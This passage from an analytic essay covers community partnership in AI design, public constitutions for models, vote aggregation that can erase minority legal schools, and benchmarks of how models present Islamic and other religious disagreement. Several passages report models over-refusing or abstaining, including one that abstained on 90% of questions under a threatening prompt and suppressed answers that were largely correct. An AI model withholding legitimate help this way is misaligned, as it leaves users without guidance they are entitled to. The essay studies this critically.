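The recordings and tools come under a licence named after *kaitiakitanga*, or guardianship. NVIDIA, whose software Te Hiku uses, says the licence limits the use of the speech data to purposes that benefit Māori. ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, reports that the licence also covers all partnerships with outside organisations. For one transcription tool, Te Hiku Media's *Kaitiakitanga License* leaves guardianship of any data with whoever submitted it. That person may allow Te Hiku to use the data to improve its service, as far as the custom attached to the data permits.

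Te Hiku accepts conditions on other people's material as well. RNZ (2024), New Zealand's public broadcaster, published the terms for Te Hiku's use of archive recordings. Te Hiku may not make money from the access or reuse the recordings beyond what the parties agreed. The terms also require a review of whether the tools have improved at handling dialects and names that are no longer in use.

Because a Māori organisation owns the project, it has much stronger control than a seat on an advisory board would give it. But while a licence gives Te Hiku grounds to object to misuse, it can't physically stop anyone from copying a recording. Recognising speech is also a different task from giving moral advice, since a model could transcribe an elder's advice perfectly without being able to tell when it applies.

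A separate Māori voice model shows that guardianship can cost money. Its developer, Keegan, thinks the three *iwi* (tribes) of the speaker, Katipa, should be its guardians rather than his university, so he chose not to release it publicly and is discussing its future with them. A local company has donated hosting and computing power for a year, but after that somebody will have to pay if the *iwi* want to keep using the model.

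### The Indigenous Protocol and AI workshops

Two workshops in Honolulu in 2019 brought together 35 invited participants, most of them Indigenous, to discuss what relationship their communities should have with AI. The resulting *Indigenous Protocol and Artificial Intelligence Position Paper* (2020), by the Indigenous Protocol and Artificial Intelligence Working Group, contains essays, fiction, a prototype and seven guidelines. "Protocol" here means the customs for starting and maintaining relationships properly. Under the guidelines, developers should work with specific communities, answer to them first, and leave them in control of their data. The participants came from peoples including the Māori, Cree, Lakota and Kanaka Maoli (Native Hawaiians), and they state that none of them speaks for a community.

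During the second workshop, a small team spent a week building Hua Kiʻi, an app that names objects in Hawaiian when a user photographs them. They used an existing image recogniser that could identify up to 90 kinds of object, collected translations from an online dictionary, and had two Hawaiian speakers correct them.

The two speakers couldn't find a Hawaiian word for "ski". They also disagreed about "backpack", so they asked people on social media and found that speakers on the eastern and western islands preferred different words. The image recogniser was a deeper problem. An earlier developer had chosen the objects it could recognise, including things like fire hydrants, which matter little in Hawaiian culture, and the team had no time to train one on objects that do. Although community members made many of the decisions, the team called the result an English app with "a veneer of Hawaiian".

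The two projects also required very different amounts of work from each volunteer. Te Hiku's 300 hours came to about seven minutes of speech per person. Hua Kiʻi relied on two experts to check every translation, and the position paper cites an estimate that fewer than 300 native speakers of Hawaiian remain. If twenty companies each asked these speakers for a week's work, they would have much less time to teach children. Paying them would help, but a community might reasonably decide that its experts should spend their time on other work.

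On the first day of the first workshop, participants held two discussions on protecting cultural knowledge. The group kept its audio recordings private, and everyone reviewed the paper before publication to remove anything that should stay among the participants. Noelani Arista, a Hawaiian historian who helped organise the workshops, warns that developers who can code but lack traditional training may bypass a community's rules about who can pass knowledge on.

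A developer can leave restricted knowledge out of an AI system, keep it in a library with access controls, or train a model on it. Leaving it out is safest. Access controls allow identity checks before material is released, though staff have to maintain the library. Training is a poor choice for anything a community would not publish, because a trained model can't reliably distinguish initiated elders from other users.

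### Writing rules with the public

In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project let members of the public write a constitution for a language model. For *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024), Huang, Liao and colleagues recruited 1,002 American adults who were broadly representative by age, gender, income and region. Participants voted on proposed rules and could add their own after casting 30 votes. They submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.

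The researchers removed duplicates and unusable statements, which left 275. Software then grouped the participants by voting pattern, producing two groups. The researchers scored each statement by multiplying the estimated share of one group that agreed with it by the estimated share of the other. A statement with 90% support in one group and 80% in the other would score 0.72. They kept statements that scored about 0.72 or higher, a cutoff chosen to match the number of ideas in Anthropic's own constitution.

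They then trained two models that differed only in their constitutions. About half of the ideas in the two constitutions overlapped, but the public's put more weight on impartiality and on access for disabled people. The models performed almost identically in maths and language. The model trained on the public's constitution showed less social bias in all nine categories tested, while human raters slightly preferred the other model on harmlessness.

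The public's model also reflected Americans' political opinions less well, by 2–3 percentage points for every political group. Huang and colleagues think this is because the model declined to give an opinion more often. People may want a chatbot to be more neutral than they are, so a survey of what a community believes can't replace asking the community how it wants a model to behave.

Huang and colleagues did not directly measure whether the model followed its rules. *C3AI* (2025) noted that nobody had yet investigated how closely such a model follows a specific principle. The hospital could run a simple test by keeping 50 cases that the participants wrote out of training and having the participants judge the model's answers to them before each release.

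OpenAI's survey began with cases instead of rules. About 1,000 people in 19 countries each reviewed 5–20 prompts and ranked four possible answers per prompt. A model that ranked the same answers by OpenAI's Model Spec agreed with the participants about 80% of the time. The largest disagreements concerned political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of conspiracy theories. Concrete cases are easier to judge than abstract principles, but somebody has to turn the judgments into rules. OpenAI's staff did this with the help of models, decided internally which changes to adopt, and didn't check the final proposals with the participants.

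The same participants also wrote criteria for good answers. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) collected around 15,000 usable criteria for 986 prompts, including some the researchers had written. The researchers published a full version and a condensed one that keeps up to four popular, compatible criteria per prompt. In a follow-up study, both versions predicted which of two answers a person would prefer with a little over 60% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing.

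One prompt asked about the economic advantages of polygyny, the marriage of one man to several women, in rural Senegal. A participant wanted the answer to explain the relevant Islamic context, while another criterion ruled out religious commentary unless the user asked for it. The condensed version of the criteria leaves out both but includes one calling for simple analogies. Hitzig and colleagues acknowledge that the condensed version often reflects the dominant views among participants.

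The choice of participants can also change a model. In *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, Sana, Wu and Wells (2026) started with 1,394 people's ratings of chatbot answers. They used a lottery to draw a panel of 145 that roughly matched American adults on seven characteristics, including religion. They trained one small Llama model on everyone's ratings and another on only the panel's ratings, a tenth of the data. An AI judge compared the models on 3,000 questions based on the public constitution from 2023 and preferred the panel's model 61.8% of the time.

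Only 56 of the 145 panellists came from the American part of the study, and no human checked the judge's rankings. The method also suits a national default better than a small tradition. Muslims are about 1% of American adults, so a panel that matched the population would include one or two.

### How a vote can erase a school

Patients in Leicester may ask whether a blood test breaks their ablution, the washing that Muslims do before prayer. Hanafi jurists generally say that it does, because flowing blood breaks ablution. Shafi'i jurists say that it doesn't. Imagine that 90 Hanafis and 10 Shafi'is vote on three possible rules for the assistant:

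| Proposed rule | Hanafis in favour | Shafi'is in favour | Total in favour | Cross-group score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Say that a blood test breaks ablution | 86 of 90 | 1 of 10 | 87% | 0.96 × 0.10 = 0.10 |
| Say that it doesn't | 4 of 90 | 9 of 10 | 13% | 0.04 × 0.90 = 0.04 |
| Ask which school the patient follows and give its ruling | 72 of 90 | 10 of 10 | 82% | 0.80 × 1.00 = 0.80 |

If the hospital adopts the most popular rule, the assistant will give every Shafi'i patient the Hanafi answer. If the hospital requires a cross-group score of at least 0.72, only the third rule passes.

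That result depends on how the hospital defines the groups. If participants disagree most about whether the assistant should be chatty, software that groups them by all their votes could form two groups of 50, each with 45 Hanafis and five Shafi'is. The first rule's 87 supporters might divide into 44 in one group and 43 in the other, for a score of 0.88 × 0.86, or 0.76. The rule that erases the Shafi'i school would then pass with the same votes.

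*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes the 2023 experiment as a kind of majority rule. This description leaves out the cross-group requirement, but it is nearly accurate for any minority too small or scattered to form its own voting group. When the people running a project already know which schools they must protect, they should define the groups by school before the vote.

Multiplying the shares also becomes stricter as more groups are added. A rule with 90% support in each of six groups would score only 0.53. The hospital could instead require, say, 70% support in every group. Any such requirement gives small groups a veto. But without a rule about blood tests, the assistant would rely on its training data, which may favour the larger school anyway. The participants therefore need to agree on a fallback for when every proposal fails, such as referring the patient to a chaplain.

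Some recent systems do follow the majority. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) trains a model to combine people's opinions into one consensus statement, instructing it to summarise everyone's views but respect the majority's decision. Given the votes above, the model would probably describe the Hanafi ruling as the consensus.

### Training, review and withdrawal

The hospital can train the agreed rules into a model or have the model consult them each time it answers. Training may make the model's behaviour more consistent. Consulting the rules slows each answer but lets the community change a rule the same day. The Collective Intelligence Project chose the second method. Its models compare each question with the community's constitution, draft an answer, check it against the rules and revise it.

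Three of the project's partner groups (Sri Lankan journalists, Nigerian influencers and the former prisoners) finished their constitutions but then hardly used the chatbots. Individuals could often get what they wanted by giving an ordinary chatbot better instructions. The project concluded that shared rules are more useful in institutions such as schools, courts and hospitals, where one person can't change the system alone. This conclusion favours the Leicester plan, but it is based on disappointing results with personal chatbots, not on a successful hospital trial.

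Partners often lose their say once a product is running. A paid committee that reads complaints and can suspend an answer would cost the hospital more than a single sign-off, but it is worth the cost because new problems will appear and people change their minds. OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI grant program update* reports that many teams in an earlier programme saw public opinion change often, sometimes from day to day. A review every six months would catch lasting changes without reopening every rule each week.

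The parties also need to agree at the start who owns the material and what happens if someone withdraws. Hospital ownership is simpler and makes maintenance easier. Community ownership prevents the hospital from selling the cases to another company, but it requires a body that can hold the rights and answer to more than one mosque. If no such body exists, a trust with members from both schools could fill that role.

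A promise to let a community withdraw its material can be hard to keep. Staff can delete a document from a library in minutes, but removing its influence from a trained model may require retraining the model. One solution is to train a separate adapter on each community's material, like those Varshney proposes, and delete the adapter if the community leaves. The agreement with the community should also cover copies, backups and the use of its name in advertising.

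### Partnership with thousands of communities

Critics can fairly object that no company could do all this with thousands of communities. Each partnership takes time to build, and some communities have only a handful of people who could do the work.

Communities can share some of the engineering. Indigenous Business Review's *Teaching the machines to speak* describes Papa Reo, a seven-year project that Te Hiku Media runs with New Zealand government funding. It aims to build a shared platform on which smaller Indigenous communities can create their own speech tools and keep control of their data. Each community would still have to collect its own recordings and make its own decisions, but it wouldn't have to build the software from scratch. Hua Kiʻi shows why it's also important to check the assumptions built into a shared tool.

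Partnership also matters more in some settings than in others. A hospital serves a limited number of communities, whose members can't easily go elsewhere, so it can work with the largest and with those most at risk from a mistake. The developer of a general chatbot can't let thousands of partners set its defaults, because their rules would conflict, but could let communities maintain optional guidance for their own members. The chatbot would have to ask other users about their tradition and tell them when it has little information about it.

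Simulating a community may overstate how much its members would agree, though it would be cheaper than consulting them. Shao (2026), in *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task*, recreated 100 human group discussions of a logic puzzle with AI agents, each starting from one participant's original answer. In the fairest comparisons, the simulated groups reached full agreement 34–44 percentage points more often than the human groups. About a fifth of the people never posted, while the agents almost always did. The gap may be different for moral questions, but a simulated meeting is doubtful evidence that real Hanafis and Shafi'is would accept a rule.

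## Showing disagreement within a tradition in a model's answers

The Hanafi and Shafi'i patients in Leicester could agree on a rule for their hospital's assistant. Someone using a general chatbot at home has made no such agreement and often won't mention which school she follows. The model still has to respond, and its developer has roughly five options for how it should do so.

### Five ways to answer one question

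Suppose a man who works next to a mosque asks whether he must join the congregation for the daily prayers or may pray at his desk. (The Friday prayer is a separate matter, because all four Sunni schools require men to attend it.) *IslamicMMLU* (Abdelaal, Al Haffar and colleagues, 2026) uses this topic in a test of Islamic knowledge. In its summary, Hanbali jurists consider congregational prayer obligatory for each individual. Shafi'i jurists consider it an obligation on the community, which is met if enough people attend, and Maliki jurists only recommend it. Hanafi jurists usually call it either an emphasised practice of the Prophet or *wajib*, a category their school places just below strict obligation.

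*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) defined three ways for a model to handle such differences. Under Overton pluralism, it gives all the reasonable answers. Under steerable pluralism, it faithfully follows a specified perspective. Under distributional pluralism, it gives each answer as often as a chosen population would. A model can also ask a question before answering, or abstain.

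| Way of answering | What the man gets | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Give the range (Overton) | All four rulings, each with its school | He may not know which one applies to him |
| Follow the named school (steerable) | The Shafi'i ruling, if he says he is a Shafi'i | He has to name a school, and the model has to know its ruling |
| Match the adherents (distributional) | One ruling, drawn in proportion to each school's following | He may get another school's ruling, or a different one tomorrow |
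| Ask first | A question about his school or mosque | He may not know, or may give up |
| Abstain | Advice to ask an imam | He learns nothing, even where the schools agree |

The name "Overton pluralism" comes from the Overton window, a political science term for the range of ideas a public finds acceptable. Sorensen and colleagues count an answer as reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if a significant part of the population would agree with it. A tester can then measure how much of the window a response covers. If a chatbot told the man about the Hanbali ruling, the Shafi'i ruling and one it had made up, it would cover two of the four positions, and one of the three rulings it gave him would be false.

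Researchers have started to build tests of this kind. *Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge* (2026) describes OvertonBench, which checks coverage against human judgements, and PluralEval, which checks it against opinions taken from real crowd discussions. According to *Coordinates of Capability* (2026), the OvertonBench researchers found that models with better coverage tended to be somewhat less politically neutral. A bland answer such as "Scholars differ, so please consult one" is therefore no substitute for a real range of views, because it is neutral but leaves out what the scholars think.

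Even within a named school, scholars disagree. In the *Minhaj*, a standard Shafi'i manual, al-Nawawi reports the view that congregational prayer is an emphasised practice, then says the sounder view is that it is a communal obligation. A model that follows the school faithfully would give al-Nawawi's ruling and perhaps mention the other view.

To match its answers to the views of a tradition's adherents, a model needs a specific population of adherents. The man would usually get the Hanafi ruling in Leicester and the Shafi'i ruling in Jakarta. This method makes sense for simulating a survey, which is one of the uses Sorensen and colleagues have in mind, but it makes little sense for advice, because other people's allegiances don't determine this man's duty.

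Asking a Muslim user first which school of law he follows works only if he can answer. Many Muslims don't think of themselves as belonging to a school, and an old legal maxim holds that a layman's school is that of his mufti. A model would probably get more useful replies by asking "Which mosque or scholar do you usually follow?" than by asking "What is your madhhab?"

Some religious authorities would prefer the model to abstain. *IslamicLegalBench* (Elmahjub, Qadir and colleagues, 2026) reports that Nahdlatul Ulama, the large Indonesian Muslim organisation, forbids chatbots to issue fatwas because AI lacks a mufti's wisdom and intuition. A Saudi "fatwa robot" uses only rulings that scholars have checked, and connects the user to a live scholar when a question goes beyond them. Malaysian scholars have recommended that an AI system either state its school or draw on several. These positions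 are compatible if a model reports what each school holds without telling the user which ruling binds him.

### Which school a model picks by default

Abdelaal and colleagues gave 26 models 10,013 multiple-choice questions in Arabic in early 2026 to see what the models do when nobody names a school. On 800 questions, all four answers are correct, one for each Sunni school. The model can reply only with a letter. A model with no preference should choose each school about 25% of the time.

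The rulings come from an encyclopedia of the four schools by the Egyptian scholar Abd al-Rahman al-Jaziri. Language models extracted them and wrote the questions. A professor at al-Azhar University in Cairo reviewed a sample of 213 from the test's Islamic law section and approved 207.

Gemini 3 Flash divided its choices almost evenly among the schools. GPT-5.1 chose the Hanbali answer 35.6% of the time, and the models built for Arabic chose the Hanafi answer 32–33% of the time. More accurate models tended to be more balanced. Newer models have since replaced the leading ones on the list, so these percentages are mainly useful for showing how the method works.

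One of the published examples shows a weakness in the method. A previously married woman wants to marry without a guardian, and the model must choose a ruling. The Hanafi ruling is that the marriage is valid, the Maliki and Shafi'i rulings are that it is invalid, and the Hanbali ruling is that it is void. A model that treats a guardian as required has to choose between three versions of the same ruling, so its choice may depend on wording. A model that chose "valid" and "invalid" equally often would pick the Hanafi answer in 50% of such cases. If Hanafi jurists are often the only ones who differ, an even-handed model could appear to favour them.

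### Checking the statistics

Even a balanced model won't choose each school exactly 200 times out of 800, so Abdelaal and colleagues used a chi-squared test to separate real preferences from chance. For each school, the tester squares the difference between the actual and expected counts, then divides the result by the expected count. The chi-squared value is the sum over the four schools.

Suppose a model chooses the four schools 220, 200, 190 and 190 times. The differences from an even split of 200 each are 20, 0, −10 and −10. Their squares add up to 600, and 600 divided by 200 is 3. A balanced model would get a value above 7.8 by chance about one time in 20, so a value of 3 is no evidence of a preference.

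With 26 models, however, a 5% false positive rate would wrongly flag one or two. Abdelaal and colleagues therefore applied the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted error rate by the number of tests, raising the threshold to about 14.9. They report that only Claude Opus 4.5, with a value of 16.06, exceeded it.

This can't be right if GPT-5.1 answered all 800 questions. A share of 35.6% is about 285 answers, or 85 more than expected. The chi-squared value is lowest if the other three schools split the remaining 515 answers evenly, and even then it is about 48, more than three times the threshold. The Arabic models' 32–33% would give at least 21. A value of 16.06 on 800 answers means that the school Claude's answers favoured most got no more than about 31%. The published result therefore finds a significant preference in Claude's answers but not in those of the models with larger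 preferences.

Fewer answers would explain the discrepancy. With 100 answers, GPT-5.1's share could give a value as low as 6, which isn't significant. For the value to stay below 14.9, the model must have given fewer than about 250 usable answers. Perhaps it often refused to choose, or somebody calculated the percentages from a subset. Abdelaal and colleagues chart how far each model's choices depart from 25%, but they don't publish the underlying counts, so readers can't tell which figure is wrong. Until they publish those counts, the study isn't sound evidence that only one of the 26 models has a preference.

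Their explanation of the Hanafi preference is also doubtful. They suggest that the Arabic models learned from Gulf texts, and that Hanafi law predominates in the Gulf. But the Hanbali school is dominant in Saudi Arabia and Qatar, the Maliki school has long been strong in the Emirates and Kuwait, and Oman is known for Ibadi Islam, which is neither Sunni nor Shia. Hanafi law predominates in Turkey, Central Asia and much of South Asia. In *Sacred or Synthetic?*, Atif, Askarbekuly and colleagues (2025) more plausibly guess that the web contains more material from the Hanafi school than from any other.

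### Whether 25% each is the right ideal

An even split is a good way to detect a hidden default. As a target for a model's behaviour, it has serious problems.

The four schools differ greatly in size. Suppose, for illustration, that 45% of a chatbot's Sunni users are Hanafi, 30% Shafi'i, 20% Maliki and 5% Hanbali. A model that picks each school equally often gives 25% of users their own school's ruling. Picking schools in proportion to their following raises this to about 34%, and always giving the Hanafi ruling raises it to 45%. None of these methods is good, and asking users which school they follow would work better than all three.

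A model can also be right on average but wrong about each group. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026) illustrates this with two groups of equal size. In one group 80% of people prefer option A, and in the other 20% do. A model that swaps the two groups' preferences still predicts correctly that half of all people prefer A. Similarly, a chatbot could choose each of the four Sunni schools 25% of the time while giving Hanbali rulings to Hanafis and Hanafi rulings to Hanbalis.

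An evenly balanced model may give one person a combination of rulings that no school accepts. Of the two schools in Leicester, the Hanafi holds that bleeding breaks a man's ablution but touching his wife's skin does not, while the Shafi'i holds the reverse. If a man who has bled and touched his wife's skin asks a chatbot about each, it might give him the Hanafi answer on touching and the Shafi'i answer on bleeding. He would then go to pray, although both schools consider his ablution broken. Jurists call this mixture *talfiq*, and many of them forbid it. A model that must pick a school without asking should at least name it and keep to it throughout the conversation.

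### Whether models know the rulings

Giving the range of views or following one school is useless if the model gets the rulings wrong. Atif and colleagues tested models' accuracy with FiqhQA, a set of 120 questions, mostly about worship, with an answer for each of the four Sunni schools in both Arabic and English. One question is whether Muslims may hold a funeral prayer for someone whose body is elsewhere. The Shafi'i and Hanbali schools allow it, and the Hanafi and Maliki schools don't.

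The best of six models, GPT-4o, gave fully correct answers 46% of the time in English and 28% in Arabic. The English results varied by school:

| Fully correct answers in English | Hanafi | Hanbali | Shafi'i | Maliki |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 56% | 49% | 41% | 37% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 50% | 42% | 36% | 34% |
| Fanar | 35% | 35% | 42% | 35% |

Atif and colleagues write that Gemini doesn't share GPT-4o's unevenness, but their own figures show nearly the same pattern. They attribute GPT-4o's results to the amount of Hanafi text online. Their answer key may also have contributed, since they know the Hanafi school best and corrected several entries where they noticed problems, so the Hanafi answers may be more reliable. Fanar's results are evidence against this explanation, because a better key should have helped it too. GPT-4o also drafted the questions and answers and judged the models,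 which may have worked in its favour, although people checked the drafts and a sample of the judgements.

These models are old, and current ones probably do much better. But a model's overall accuracy still would not show a gap like the one between 56% and 37%, and a Maliki user could not tell that she was getting less accurate answers.

Atif and colleagues also tried to make models abstain when unsure. They told them to say "I don't know" if they had the slightest doubt, and threatened them with jail. On the Arabic questions, Gemini abstained 90% of the time and got almost everything else right. Without the warning, though, it had given fully or partly correct answers to 77% of the Arabic questions, so the warning also suppressed many answers that would have been at least partly correct. On the English questions, GPT-4o never abstained under the milder of two warnings and got about 45% wrong.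 The study used only 48 questions in each language, and it breaks the results down by model and language but not by school. It therefore doesn't show whether models abstain more often on Maliki law, where GPT-4o had the most reason to.

IslamicLegalBench covers more of the tradition. Elmahjub and colleagues drew its 718 items from 38 legal texts in seven schools, including the Twelver and Zaydi schools of Shia Islam and the nearly extinct Zahiri school. They tested nine models, and the best was right only 68% of the time. The models did worst on tasks that require exact knowledge, such as listing the conditions of a contract, and better on open-ended reasoning, where a general understanding helps more. This is a problem for showing disagreement, because schools often differ in such details and a model can give a fluent explanation of the wrong ruling.

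Six of the nine models also accepted false premises more than 40% of the time. One question describes a famous Hanafi work as a major Maliki one and asks what makes its method typically Maliki. A model that accepts the premise makes up a difference between the schools or hides a real one.

The benchmark is broad but hardly tests whether a model can compare schools. Only five of its 718 items are in the cross-school synthesis category. The example Elmahjub and colleagues print for that category contrasts Abu Hanifa with his student Abu Yusuf, who both belong to the Hanafi school.

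### Accepting any legitimate ruling

A test can also give full marks for any ruling that a recognised school supports. *SAHM* (Elbadry, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) does this in a benchmark for Arabic finance that includes 2,000 questions based on published fatwas. Elbadry and colleagues found significant disagreement between schools, such as one permitting what another forbids, in 289 of these questions (14.4%). The share was 22% for *zakat*, the obligatory alms, which schools calculate differently, and 8% for *riba*, or usury, which they all prohibit. They say that for disputed questions the reference answer lists the valid alternatives and the scoring accepts any of them.

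How well this works depends on the reference answers. The AI judge is told to check whether a response gives the same central ruling as the reference, so it would probably mark down a legitimate ruling that the reference leaves out. Eight of the 13 websites that supplied the fatwas are Saudi, which makes such omissions more likely for Maliki or Shia rulings. The multiple-choice version is riskier because it allows only one correct option.

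Elbadry and colleagues examined 500 wrong answers and attributed them to real errors, such as invented evidence, rather than to legitimate differences between schools. This is reassuring about the overall scores, but less so about the one in seven fatwa questions that are disputed.

The three scoring rules can give very different verdicts on the same model. Take one that knows Hanbali law perfectly and gives the Hanbali ruling to everybody:

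| Test | What it rewards | Result for the all-Hanbali model |
|---|---|---|
| IslamicMMLU's 800 questions | Choosing each school equally often | The worst possible, with a chi-squared value of 2,400 |
| FiqhQA | Giving the ruling of the school named in the question | Correct for Hanbalis, and for others only where their schools agree |
| SAHM's disputed fatwas | Giving any legitimate ruling | Full marks |

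FiqhQA's rule comes closest to what a believer needs, provided she names her school. SAHM's rule is a fairer test of models, because it doesn't mark them down when the question leaves out the school. But a developer who optimised a model for SAHM's rule would have no reason to make it mention a second opinion.

### What chatbots say about music

Multiple-choice tests can't show how a model presents a dispute in its own words. *AI and Authenticity in Islamic Research* comes closer to showing this because it examined open-ended answers that people in Australia and Britain collected from six chatbots. One question was whether Islam allows music, with a request to explain the different opinions.

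The most common answer was that music is permissible under certain conditions. Other answers described it as strictly prohibited or defended it as part of Sufi devotion. ChatGPT and Gemini leaned toward conditional permission, DeepSeek leaned toward prohibition, and Claude sometimes included the Sufi view. Even a user who asked for the full range of views could therefore get a different impression of Islam depending on which chatbot she used.

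Across all the questions in the study, the chatbots scored 4.4 out of 5 for interpreting the Qur'an but only 2.3 for sensitivity to differences between schools. They often merged several opinions into one without saying who held which. This defeats the purpose of pluralism, even if the answer looks pluralist, because a reader can't identify her own school's view. Users also saw different amounts of disagreement. The Australian answers about ablution discussed the schools' differences over touching women, bleeding and eating camel meat, while the British answers mostly kept to broad principles.

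The study is only suggestive because participants chose their own chatbots and versions, and the analysis covers five of the ten sets of questions and doesn't report how many answers followed each pattern.

### Jewish, Christian, Buddhist and Hindu disagreement

Most of this evidence concerns Sunni Islam, and tests of how models present other traditions' disputes seem to be scarce. Wu and Bodhwani reviewed 70 works on pluralistic alignment and related topics published up to October 2026. Only four met their criteria for Overton pluralism, and all four measured coverage against a population as a whole, with none doing so for a country or a subgroup such as the members of one religion. Their strict criteria may have excluded relevant work. The closest Christian example is probably Kadous and colleagues' comparison of seven Protestant traditions, but they left the disputed questions out of their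 final test.

Getting a model to present a range of positions is becoming easier. Earlier systems did this by combining a main model with several models that each represented a community. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a way to train a single small model to present the range directly. Deciding which positions belong in the range is harder.

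IslamicMMLU was able to use questions with four correct answers because the four Sunni schools recognise one another as valid and al-Jaziri had already set out their rulings side by side. Some Jewish disputes would fit the same format. Ashkenazi Jews traditionally avoid rice and beans at Passover, many Sephardi Jews eat them, and each community accepts that the other is following a valid custom. The Hindu calendar has similar cases, since Smarta and Vaishnava Hindus sometimes celebrate Krishna's birthday on different days.

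The answer "both are correct" doesn't fit other disputes. Theravada monks may eat meat if nobody killed the animal for them, but some Mahayana scriptures condemn eating meat altogether, so a Chinese Buddhist nun might not accept that answer. Baptists hold that baptising an infant isn't baptism at all, whereas Catholics, Orthodox and Lutherans hold that it is. For disputes like these, a test could check whether the model's answer describes each position in terms its adherents would accept and mentions that each side rejects the other's position.

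### Leaving the believer without guidance

A man who asks whether he may pray at his desk wants to know what to do, and four rulings with Arabic labels may not help him. The Gospel Coalition's graders similarly faulted Gemini for hedging about Christianity. Atif and colleagues argue that abstaining isn't enough either in complex matters, such as financial dealings, and that a system should notice what is missing from the question and ask about it.

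The complaint is fair to many answers that give a range of views, but a good one can still give him useful guidance. It would begin with what the four schools share. All of them encourage him to join the congregation, and in the main position of each, a prayer he says alone still counts. It would then give the practical difference. A Hanbali would say he sins by staying at his desk without an excuse, while a Maliki would say he only misses a reward. It would end with a question about which scholar or mosque he follows. This takes about five sentences, and he can act on it even if he never replies.

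The model should present a narrower range of rulings as it learns more about the person asking. If the man has already said he is a Hanbali, listing all four rulings amounts to telling him that his school's obligation is optional.

### Giving fringe views equal standing

Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge that a badly defined window can create false balance by making a marginal view appear equal to a well-supported one. They suggest stating how much support each answer has, but note that models struggled to do this in 2024.

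Within a tradition, support for a view can mean its number of followers or its scholarly standing, and the two may conflict. In the illustration above, only 5% of users are Hanbali, so a developer who left out views with less than 10% support would drop a school that all the others recognise. But scholarly standing can be too broad a test. The 2005 conference in Jordan recognised the Zahiri school, which has hardly any followers today. Its most famous jurist, Ibn Hazm, held that a man who hears the call to prayer and stays away without an excuse hasn't validly prayed. A model that listed this as one of five equal options would needlessly alarm the man at his desk.

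It would be better to choose which views to include by their scholarly standing, and to decide how much space each gets by how many people follow it. The chatbot could mention Ibn Hazm's view in one clause, noting that few Muslims now follow his school, or leave it out unless a student asks about the history of the question. It can leave out a view with neither standing nor followers, such as one preacher's claim on a video channel, unless the user brings it up.

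### Disputes that a tradition considers closed

Presenting several views within a tradition can imply that believers are free to choose among them, which some traditions deny. In 1994, Pope John Paul II declared that the Church has no authority to ordain women and that Catholics must hold this judgement definitively. Many Catholics disagree. Saying "Catholics hold a range of views on women priests" accurately describes Catholics' opinions but misrepresents the Church's teaching, while "The Church doesn't permit it" states the teaching but leaves out the disagreement.

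The four Sunni schools recognise one another, but their followers don't all believe that all four schools' answers are correct. Atif and colleagues cite a saying of the Prophet that a jurist who errs still earns a reward for a sincere effort, which implies that he can be wrong. Classical theorists disagreed over whether every qualified jurist is right or only one is and the rest are excused. A Hanbali may therefore think a Maliki ruling is mistaken and still accept that his Maliki neighbour can properly follow it. Some Salafi Muslims go further. They reject any duty to follow a school and prefer to judge each ruling by its evidence in the Qur'an and hadith.

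A model can handle this by describing the status of a dispute as well as the positions in it. It could tell a Catholic that her Church considers the question of women priests settled, that many Catholics and some theologians don't, and that the official position hasn't changed. It could tell the man near the mosque that each school regards the others' rulings as legitimate to follow, though not necessarily as true. A critic who thinks the dispute should be open or closed will still object, but can't fairly call the answer inaccurate.

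## Testing models for caricature and omission

A model can state every Sunni ruling on prayer correctly and still handle religion badly when the prompt isn't about rulings. If it is asked to write as a Muslim engineer, it may write a character who talks only about his faith. This is caricature, which exaggerates a group's supposed traits and erases the differences between its members. If a widow asks the same model how to get through her first month alone, it may suggest friends, exercise and a therapist but no congregation. Researchers say a model has an omissive bias when it regularly leaves out a perspective that would be relevant. They mostly test for the two faults separately, which is a problem because a model can pass a test for religious caricature by never mentioning religion.

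### A score for caricature

In *CoMPosT*, Cheng, Piccardi and Yang (2023) proposed an early measure of caricature in text that a model writes as somebody else. They define a caricature as text that makes its subject easy to identify and exaggerates the identifying features. They didn't test religious personas, but their method could be applied to one, such as a Buddhist commenting on computers.

1. Generate three sets of 100 comments. In the first, "a person" comments on computers. In the second, a Buddhist comments on no particular topic. In the third, which is the one being tested, a Buddhist comments on computers.
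2. Train a classifier on 80% of the first and third sets, and see whether it can tell the remaining comments apart. If it does no better than chance, the Buddhist sounds like anybody else and isn't a caricature.
3. Find the words that distinguish the first two sets, perhaps "battery" for computers and "mindfulness" for the Buddhist. Turn the words into vectors, which are lists of numbers representing their meaning in context. Subtracting the average computer vector from the average Buddhist one gives a direction that leads from computers to Buddhism.
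4. Measure how closely each set of comments matches that direction. Then rescale the results so that the first set scores 0 and the second scores 1.

Suppose the three sets have similarities of 0.10, 0.30 and 0.24. The exaggeration score is then (0.24 − 0.10) / (0.30 − 0.10), or 0.7, which means that the model, when asked to discuss computers as a Buddhist, mostly discussed Buddhism.

Cheng and colleagues applied this method to GPT-4 with 15 personas and 30 pairs of topics. The classifier could identify every persona. In forum comments, the nonbinary, Black, Hispanic, Middle Eastern and conservative personas had the highest exaggeration scores. Broad topics produced more exaggeration than specific ones, and "Philosophy and Religion" was among the five worst. Asking a model what a Hindu thinks about life will therefore probably produce more caricature than asking what a Hindu thinks about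 a particular inheritance dispute.

A low score doesn't rule out stereotypes. The simulated women scored low even though one of them fit a stereotype by being delighted with her new vacuum cleaner. The test also works less well on religious topics. If a simulated Buddhist comments on meditation, the test discards words common to both default sets and may count a relevant remark about her temple as exaggeration. Researchers still use the test, and *Shachi* (2025), a framework for simulating groups of people, includes it as a benchmark task. But the test compares a model's output only with other output from the same model, so it can't show whether real Buddhists write that way.

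### Comparing models with people

Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024) compared models' answers with people's in *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups*. They recruited 3,200 participants in the United States and studied 16 identities based on race, gender, age and disability. Some participants answered as members of a group, and others imitated a group they didn't belong to. Four models from 2023 also answered as members of these groups, 100 times for each group and question.

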